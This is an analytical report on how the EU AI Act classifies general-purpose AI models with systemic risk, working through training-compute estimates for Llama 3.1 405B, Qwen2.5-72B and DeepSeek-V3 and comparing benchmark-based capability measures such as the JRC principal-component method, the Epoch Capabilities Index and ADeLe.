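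The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers should calculate compute. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, only compute can trigger the duty to notify until a delegated act adds other indicators, which is narrower than the wording of Article 52(1) suggests. Whether the AI Office is notified of a model may therefore depend on the provider's own estimate of compute. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) probably refers to the same guidelines, because the 10^23 FLOP criterion it describes matches the July 2025 version, although it gives two conflicting dates in 2026 for them.

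### Two ways to estimate compute

One method starts from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of processors (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the share of the peak speed they reached on average:

C = N × L × H × U

One example in the guidelines is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 processor-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, and the guidelines assume it ran at half that speed. The total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

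Utilisation is the least certain input, and it doesn't appear on a bill as processor-hours usually do. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts it at between 20% and 60% for language models, so an outsider who knows every other input could still be wrong by a factor of up to three. (This report, one of the six external studies for the Joint Research Centre, shares an author and most of its title with Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper.) Peak speed can also mislead, because it depends on the number format. Processors run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

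The other method starts from the model's architecture. During training, a model processes tokens in a forward pass, and a backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For P parameters and D tokens, this gives:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The guidelines give this formula for dense transformers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The guidelines give no shortcut formula for such models, but their general rule is to count the operations the model performs. Under that rule, P should include only the parameters that are active for a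 given token, as Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend.

### Three worked examples

The inputs below are figures that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek published for their own models. Anyone can check the parameter counts, because all three companies released the weights, but the token counts are known only from the companies' own reports.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Compared with 10^25 |
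|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times the threshold |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% of the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% of the threshold |

Llama is well above the threshold by any reasonable method. The simple formula ignores the extra work of relating the tokens in a long text to one another, but a more detailed calculation cited by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The hardware figures are also consistent with the simple estimate. At 40% utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100s would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

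Qwen2.5-72B is harder to classify because its estimated training compute, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to the threshold. The guidelines accept any estimation method if the provider documents its assumptions and judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The estimate could therefore correspond to a true value of 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is similarly ambiguous. The Qwen estimate also leaves out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. A notification must give the total to two significant figures, which is more precise than the permitted error justifies.

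Total training compute can also grow after release. Under the guidelines, any later training by the same provider counts as part of the model's lifecycle, and the provider should keep monitoring compute throughout. A model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if further training added 27% to its compute.

For DeepSeek-V3, the result depends on which parameters go into the formula. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure and far above the threshold. A regulator who used the headline parameter count would presume that the model had high-impact capabilities, even though its training compute was a third of the threshold. The next section compares the three models' benchmark scores to see whether its capabilities match its compute.

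The choice of method can also decide whether a borderline model crosses the threshold of 10^25. Across 23 models that could be estimated both ways, Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A provider that may use either method can report the lower figure. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. The annex to their study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean puts the model above the threshold. Reporting both figures would help whichever mean the Commission chose, because the AI Office could use a large gap between them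 to decide where to ask questions.

### What counts towards the total

Both formulas require a rule about which compute to include. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. According to the Joint Research Centre, the work of its outside experts informed the guidelines but differs from them on several points.

| Compute spent on | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
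|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that the provider keeps private | Counts, including outputs it discards | Does not count if the data could train other models |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Does not count if the data could train other models |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
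| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Usually does not count |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new model combines | All of it counts | Depends on the technique; for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, only the largest counts |

The disagreement over synthetic data is mostly about practicality. Erben and colleagues argue that generated text is much like any other data set because it keeps its value, other developers can reuse it, and an auditor may be unable to tell it from human writing. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute, and the Commission's guidelines follow the recital more closely. The guidelines and the study also differ on combined models. If a developer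 builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total is 10^26 FLOP under the guidelines and 10^25 FLOP under the study's rule.

The formula 6 × P × D omits the compute used to generate training data, which can be large when most outputs are discarded. Suppose a model generates ten answers to each question and trains only on the best. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about two operations per parameter. For each token the model trains on, it uses about 20 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for training, so the formula captures less than a quarter of the total. The ratio of generation to training compute can be far higher. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to choose each move as to train on it.

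Leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model can understate the compute behind a smaller model trained on its output. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10^22. If the developer keeps the data private, both count, for a total of 8.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B do not count. If the developer publishes the data, the total drops to 4.8 × 10^22, although the model is the same.

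Providers below the threshold may not have the figures needed to calculate cumulative training compute. For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The broader, cumulative definition applies to models with systemic risk and to checking whether a model poses systemic risk. A provider that assumes its model is ordinary therefore has little reason to record how much compute it used to generate data, but the AI Office would need that figure if it doubted the assumption.

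### What parameter and token counts leave out

A model's total parameter count roughly indicates how much it can store, and its active parameter count roughly indicates how much computation it does per token. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but less than a tenth as many active parameters. The AI Office would need both figures to apply criterion (a).

Even for dense models, ranking by parameter count can give the wrong order for training compute. The guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and one with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the larger one on 3.3 trillion. Developers often train small models for longer than they need to, because small models are cheaper to run once customers are using them.

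Token counts are ambiguous because a model can be trained on the same data repeatedly. One model in the guidelines was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The total is the right figure for calculating compute, but 61 billion is the more natural measure of the data set's size, which is what criterion (b) covers. A provider that reported 10 trillion would make its data look far more varied than it was. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, so the same books can yield different counts, and text tokens are not comparable with image or sound tokens.

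Filtering makes the size of a data set even less informative. A developer that discards most of its data because it is repetitive or badly written has fewer tokens but often gets a better model. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, therefore argues that data volume is a far less reliable proxy than compute. The submission came from people with an interest in the outcome, but independent evidence supports the point. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy on it. Further training on carefully made synthetic data raised the accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. The gain was on one narrow kind of task, and small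 models still seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones.

Criterion (b) covers both the quality and the size of the data set, and quality is harder to assess. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* lists only size. No agreed measure of quality exists, and it is hard to see how one could work for all models. Quality depends on the purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Data that is excellent for teaching chemistry may be useless for teaching conversation. Developers can measure how much of a data set is duplicated, or have another model grade each document, but the grades reflect what the developer was looking for. The most direct test is to train a model on the data and measure its performance, but by then the regulator could test the model itself instead of assessing the data.

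It is therefore better to describe data quality than to score it. The AI Office can ask a provider what it did to its data and use the answer to interpret other evidence, for example to explain why a model performs better than expected for its compute.

### Records that would help

Four kinds of record would add the most to the standard figures.

The data mix is the share of training tokens that came from each type of source, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and from each major language. It indicates what a model is likely to be good at, and so which tests are worth running. Annex XI already requires providers to document the type and origin of the data, but not the proportions. The public summary of training content gives some of the same information.

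The share of synthetic data matters because the same number of tokens can represent very different amounts of compute. A useful record would give the number of tokens generated, the number kept, the model that produced them and whether the data is public. A provider needs these facts to apply the Commission's counting rule, so asking for them adds little work if the provider has applied the rule properly. A provider that bought the data may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

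A provider that uses distillation should name the teacher model and its version, and record how many of the teacher's outputs the new model was trained on. The guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the compute total, so this record may be the only sign that a model with a low total was trained on the outputs of one of the most capable models. Providers may be reluctant to supply it, especially if the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid such use. They may also have collected a teacher's outputs from the web without knowing it.

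Records should list compute used for reinforcement learning separately, because post-training no longer always takes only the 1% or so of compute that was once usual. Erben and colleagues report that post-training took about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and that the improvement was disproportionately large for the compute used. They admit that they would not have predicted this a year earlier. R1 dates from January 2025 and is a single case, since most developers don't publish how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training.

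Their own proposal would make this harder to see. To reduce paperwork, it would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This is sensible for checking a model against a threshold, because an error of 20% rarely matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But for judging capability, the reduction in paperwork isn't worth the lost information, since the exemption could cover a model with almost the same compute split as R1.

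Providers have to keep these records during training because they often can't reconstruct them later. Large developers track what they spend on compute, but not necessarily what each part was for. If two jobs share a processor, the logs can't show how much each one used. Raw logs are also unwieldy because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 processors. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for each stage of training, along with the number and type of processors, the running time, the architecture and the method of calculation. A provider that kept none of these records could still estimate the compute for each stage as 6 × P × D if it knew how many tokens the model had processed.

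Trade secrecy also affects the choice of method. Providers guard their architecture and the size of their data sets more closely than their hardware use, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer hardware figures as the main basis for regulation. But a hardware total doesn't show how much compute went to pre-training, reinforcement learning or data generation. To get that breakdown, the AI Office has to ask for the more sensitive information and rely on the confidentiality rules to protect it.

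### When the provider or the regulator doesn't know

A company that modifies someone else's model may have complete records of its own work and none of the original training. The guidelines normally treat the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The guidelines give no substitute figure for the new model's cumulative compute, which should include the training of any weights it starts from. A company that spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a model of unknown origin therefore can't tell whether the result is above the systemic-risk threshold. The simplest remedy would be for the original provider to publish its compute figure.

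Outsiders have only estimates for closed models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more, and another 126, nearly 40% of the list, that might have been.

Annex XIII accepts estimates of cost, time or energy instead of a count of operations, but these must be converted into compute. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, and the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same budget buys about 80% more compute after two years. Developers also disagree about whether training costs include salaries and failed experiments. Such estimates can show that a model is far above or below the threshold, but are too rough to settle a close case.

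When a provider reports a figure, the AI Office can compare it with other evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest checking the hardware and architecture estimates against each other and against energy use, and looking more closely at models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Consistent figures do not rule out fraud, because a provider could adjust them all to match. Cloud companies' records would provide independent evidence, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers own theirs. Erben and colleagues doubt that the current Act lets the regulator demand these records, and suggest that providers could request them voluntarily as proof of compliance.

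They also recommend that providers notify the AI Office when they commit the processors, when training ends, and when the model is final. The AI Office could then replace a forecast with measured figures. Their most far-reaching proposal is to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. None of the three models in the worked examples would exceed that threshold.

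## Benchmark scores as a measure of general capability

Classification under Article 51(1)(a) depends on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The direct way to find out is to give all the models the same tests, since parameters, data and compute only describe how a provider built a model. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, so the AI Office would have to combine results from several and decide how high the combined score must be.

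*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes combining a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and comparing it with the number for a reference model. The study presents its worked example as a proof of concept and leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

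### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues look for benchmarks that developers already use, that test general abilities, and that differ enough to cover a wide range of skills. Providers should have access to every question so they can test their own models, although the authority could keep a hidden set to catch models trained on the published ones. A benchmark must also leave the best models room to improve. The researchers count a benchmark as saturated, and would phase it out, once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score.

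If a benchmark takes too much money or time to run, the authority would choose a fixed, smaller set of questions from it. As a rule of thumb, the limits are $1,000 to run the benchmark through a public API on a model of similar quality, and three days for one skilled person to set it up and run it.

These criteria lead to six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | In the worked example? |
|---|---|---|
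| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, with ten answer options per question | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions that can take a human expert over 30 minutes | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a collection of maths questions | Yes |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of its 500 problems | Fixing faults in real software, as an agent | No |
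| MLE-bench Lite | Machine-learning engineering, as an agent | No |

The worked example omits both agent benchmarks, which test how well a model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Its results therefore show only how well models answer questions and write short programs.

### From a table of scores to one number

The method needs a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues compiled one for 33 models in early 2025 and filled in a few missing scores with statistical estimates.

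They then standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average from every score and dividing the result by a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. A standardised score of 1 means that a model scored one typical spread above average. Without this step, the benchmark with the widest range of scores would have the most influence on the result.

The next step is to find the first principal component. Suppose there were only two benchmarks, and each model were a dot on a chart with one score on each axis. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its combined score. With four benchmarks the calculation is the same, but in four dimensions. The combined score is a weighted sum of the individual scores,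 using the weights that separate the models most. These weights depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table, and nobody sets them by judgement.

The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied it to 77 openly available models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. The paper interpreted the first component as general capability because it was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Within a family of models trained in the same way, a model's score on this component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

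Finally, the authority chooses a reference model that it considers just capable enough to belong in the class. That model's combined score becomes the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they call this choice arbitrary and say the authority should choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds.

### The calculation for GPT-4o

For the four benchmarks in the example, the method gives a formula in which M stands for a model's score on MMLU-Pro, G for GPQA Diamond, L for MATH Level 5 and H for HumanEval, each entered as a fraction between 0 and 1:

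Combined score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

The constant at the end sets the average model in the table to zero. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight per percentage point because the models' scores on it vary least. The typical spread is about 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 24 on HumanEval. After standardisation, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%.

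GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, in the order of the formula:

1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25 = 0.98

The study reports 0.993. The small difference is because the printed weights are rounded. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach that cut-off.

The study also offers a simpler version that gives each benchmark a weight of about a quarter, which is effectively a plain average. GPT-4o's average is 63.8%, and the same nine models reach it. Principal component analysis therefore does not change the classification for this table, and a plain average would be much easier to explain to a provider or a court.

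### Benchmark scores beside compute

The table includes the three models from the compute examples in the previous section.

| Model | Training compute, relative to 10^25 FLOP | Combined score | Against GPT-4o's 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 1.827 | Passes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79% | 1.108 | Passes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 380% | 0.523 | Fails |

The compute threshold and the benchmark cut-off give opposite results for all three models. Moving the cut-off would change which models pass, but not their order by combined score, which is the exact reverse of their order by compute.

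DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on all four benchmarks, which makes that comparison more convincing than the one between Qwen and Llama. Qwen beat Llama only on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, while Llama scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Qwen's higher combined score therefore reflects its strength in science and maths, and a set of benchmarks with more coding or general knowledge could put Llama ahead.

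Llama is also the oldest of the three, and training methods improve quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about six-fold a year, though their estimates for individual model families imply anything from no reduction to a 50-fold one. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1. At a six-fold annual rate, five months of progress would halve the compute required, but DeepSeek reported using less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1. DeepSeek therefore looks much more efficient than its competitors, which is the case a compute threshold handles worst.

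### Screening out weaker models

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money on models that are plainly not among the best. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest three steps, with percentages that they call illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
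3. Run the remaining benchmarks, including the two for agents, and calculate the combined score.

The first two steps add little cost, since most developers run MMLU-Pro anyway and the other two benchmarks are cheap.

The first step removes 19 of the 33 models in the study's table. It is unclear whether the second step rules out models that miss either minimum score or only those that miss both. If missing one is enough, it removes three more models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond. That leaves 11 models for the expensive tests, including all nine that reach the GPT-4o cut-off.

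One faulty test could wrongly end the inquiry. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, scored only 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in this table and would have failed at the first step. The score was low because of a fault in the test, in which R1 kept reaching its output limit before it gave an answer. R1's combined score was −2.658, third from last, while DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. The AI Office would need to check for such faults before it accepts a low score as grounds to end the inquiry.

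### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether small changes to the data would reorder the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings, and 0 if half the pairs are reversed. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so each value of tau corresponds to a number of reversed pairs.

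| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs out of 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points added to scores | 0.97 | 9 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

The study also gives a second, lower value of 0.72 for noise of 10 points, without explaining it. Removing models from the table had even less effect than removing benchmarks. Tau averaged 0.98 over 100 trials that each removed 20 models at random.

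The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but the annex that reports the tests describes them as preliminary. The tests support a narrower conclusion, because the table runs from Llama 2 (2023) to o3-mini (2025) and most pairs of models are so far apart that moderate noise could hardly reverse their order. A high rank correlation (tau) for the whole table is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the method ranks the few models near the cut-off, which are the ones a regulator would argue over.

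The first component explains 69% of the variation in this table, the second 18% and the third 6%. The single score therefore leaves out almost a third of the differences between models. Some of that is real specialisation, such as one model's strength in maths and another's in coding, and some is probably error. Llama 2 7B, a small model, scores 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, but 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. This reflects either a faulty test or a poor estimate of a missing score. Three models, including DeepSeek-R1, score below 11% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give about 25%. A simple rule that flags any score well below chance would have caught all three.

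A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the component measures general capability. It captures whatever the benchmarks have in common, which could include skill at exam-style questions or training on similar material. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses correlations among 56 benchmarks to examine whether they measure what they claim to. It cites earlier work in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. If tests with such different aims rank models similarly, a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate how much new information its scores add.

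### Placing the cut-off

Principal component analysis ranks the models but can't determine where the most advanced group ends. Nine models in the table qualify if GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do if the reference is o1-preview, leaving out DeepSeek-V3, Qwen and Llama. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

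The proposed rule for updating the cut-off places it between the least capable of the most advanced models and the most capable of the rest. The authority must therefore decide which models are the most advanced before applying the rule. The AI Act does not settle this, so it remains a policy decision, although benchmark scores can make it easier to defend.

GPT-4o is an awkward reference because several models have almost the same score. Mistral Large is just below it at 0.942, and Qwen2.5-72B is just above it at 1.108. If each benchmark score has an independent error of 2.5 points, the smallest amount of noise in the study's tests, the combined score typically moves by about 0.13. If the cut-off stays fixed, Mistral Large would then score above it about one time in three, and Qwen would score below it about one time in five.

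A cut-off in a gap between models' scores would be safer. In the same table, no model scores between 1.337 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 1.779 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, six models would qualify, and a cut-off slightly below its score would leave a margin on both sides. Such gaps close as developers release new models, so the AI Office would have to look for a new one at each update. It should also publish the margin of error, because a provider whose model scores 0.05 above the cut-off has good reason to ask for a second test.

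Because the combined score is a weighted sum, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A model can reach the cut-off without matching the leaders on any single benchmark, or match them in one important field and still fall short overall. The score measures average capability, whereas Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, without specifying whether this means all of them, most of them or an average.

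### How quickly the tests age

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the instructions for running the tests every six months. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that this is not too often. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, while the ten best models at the time of writing were within about 0.2 units of one another. At that rate, a cut-off left unchanged for six months would fall behind by more than the gap between the first and tenth models.

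The JRC example was out of date when Hobbhahn and colleagues published the study on 10 October 2025, because its ranking dates from February. O3-mini had already reached 95% on MATH Level 5 and 97% on HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that HumanEval may no longer have distinguished between leading models by May 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the best models' scores rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

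The formula can no longer separate models once they approach the maximum. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a combined score of 4.90, and 95% on each gives 4.39. This difference of about 0.5 is roughly the same as the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

Harder tests postpone the problem only briefly, as Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. At the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the most difficult benchmarks in their collection were still well beyond the best models, although they thought their difficulty estimates were probably too high. One of the most difficult was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of advanced maths problems. In its announcement of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

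Developers then move on to other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares models on newer benchmarks such as Agents' Last Exam, which covers multi-step professional work, and on an internal benchmark. This shift weakens the argument that testing adds little to providers' work because they run the standard benchmarks anyway. It also brings two of the selection criteria into conflict, because the tests that still separate the best models may be too new to be widely accepted, or may not be public.

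Benchmarks can also contain errors that nobody notices for years. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of an earlier coding benchmark whose problems people had checked. In February 2026 it audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

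If the 50-problem subset in the JRC basket is representative, it would contain about eight flawed problems. Flawed problems can also prevent the saturation rule from removing a benchmark. If honest solutions can score at most 84%, the best models may never come within a point of 100%, as the rule requires. Hobbhahn and colleagues let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, but the regulator must first know about the errors, which in this case were found through an audit by a developer with an interest in the results.

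If the AI Office replaced a benchmark, it would have to run the new one on the reference model and enough others, not just on new models. It would need those scores to recalculate the averages, spreads and weights in the formula, which all come from the table. This would be easier if the Office ran the old and new benchmarks side by side for one six-month period, while the older models are still available.

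### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The principal-component method works best when every model has a score on every benchmark, but public results are rarely that complete. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number needed to cover every model on every benchmark. Their method, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, can handle missing scores.

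The index borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability (C), and each benchmark a difficulty (D) and a slope (a), which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level of difficulty. The expected score is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A statistical program finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models that were tested on both.

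Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix its capability scale. It gives the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. With these values, the formula predicts a score of about 72% for a model at GPT-5's level and about 4% for one at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The index improves on the JRC method for classification. It gives a 90% credible interval for every model except the two that fix the scale, so the AI Office could see whether a model is clearly above a cut-off or too close to it to tell. It also corrects for guessing and known errors. For example, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its easier tiers and 40% of its hardest, and that Epoch AI rescales the scores accordingly. The page lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, compared with four benchmarks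 and 33 models for the JRC method. Epoch AI also uses each model's best result across different settings, which reduces the effect of a single faulty run.

It also excludes models with too little useful evidence, requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90%. O3-mini, the top model in the JRC table, had only two of its four scores in that range, so the JRC basket alone would not have been enough to place it.

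The index has drawbacks as a legal standard. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a model's value may shift when new results arrive for other models, so a model could cross a fixed cut-off without being changed or retested. Highly specialised models can get low values despite being very capable in their own field. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones, though Epoch AI reduces this bias with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified among the index's benchmarks. Google DeepMind, which also develops leading models, funded the 2025 paper and employs two of its authors, and a competitor contesting a classification would probably raise this.

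Like the JRC method, the index reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second component distinguished between models strong in coding but weak in vision and maths and the rest.

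### Measuring separate abilities with ADeLe

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) keeps measurements of different abilities separate until a later stage. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, addresses the earlier legal question of whether a model is general-purpose, but its measurements could also inform decisions about systemic risk.

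ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that starts from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires. For example, a question might require little attention and search but a lot of quantitative reasoning. The ADeLe collection contains more than 16,000 rated questions.

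Evaluators then test a model on the questions, and for each ability they find the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When they measure one ability at a given level, they leave out questions that demand more of any other ability, because the model might get those wrong for lack of the other ability. Burden and colleagues focus on attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

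GPT-4o averaged 3.90 across these abilities, Llama 3.1 405B 3.73 and o1 5.33. GPT-4o ranked above Llama, as it did in the principal-component example. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.40, above both GPT-4o and the much larger Llama. This result supports asking providers to record which teacher model they used.

Burden and colleagues reject plain averages of benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a model could guess. This seems to conflict with the simplified version of the JRC capability method. But the differences between benchmarks distort comparisons mainly when models take different tests, or when the tests change from one year to the next. If every model is tested on the same set of benchmarks, an average can still rank them sensibly. It can't show whether a score of 60% on this year's set is better than 70%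 on last year's, which is the kind of comparison ADeLe's scales are meant to make possible.

The scales are harder to relate to human ability. The study proposes calibrating them so that, for example, about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. At level 5, researchers would need to test around 100,000 people to expect one correct answer, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions. This difficulty matters less for systemic risk, because Article 3(64) compares models with other models, not with people.

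Choosing a threshold is no easier with ADeLe. Burden and colleagues discuss 4.0 as a possible minimum for general-purpose models and give GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include, but GPT-4o's average in their table is 3.90. In their results, the choice of threshold also affects the outcome much more than the type of average does. For the models they tested, arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means usually differed by less than 0.1.

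ADeLe can also help the AI Office choose its benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that ADeLe's ratings show which abilities a benchmark demands and at what levels. The AI Office could use them to check whether a proposed set of benchmarks covers different abilities or tests the same one several times.

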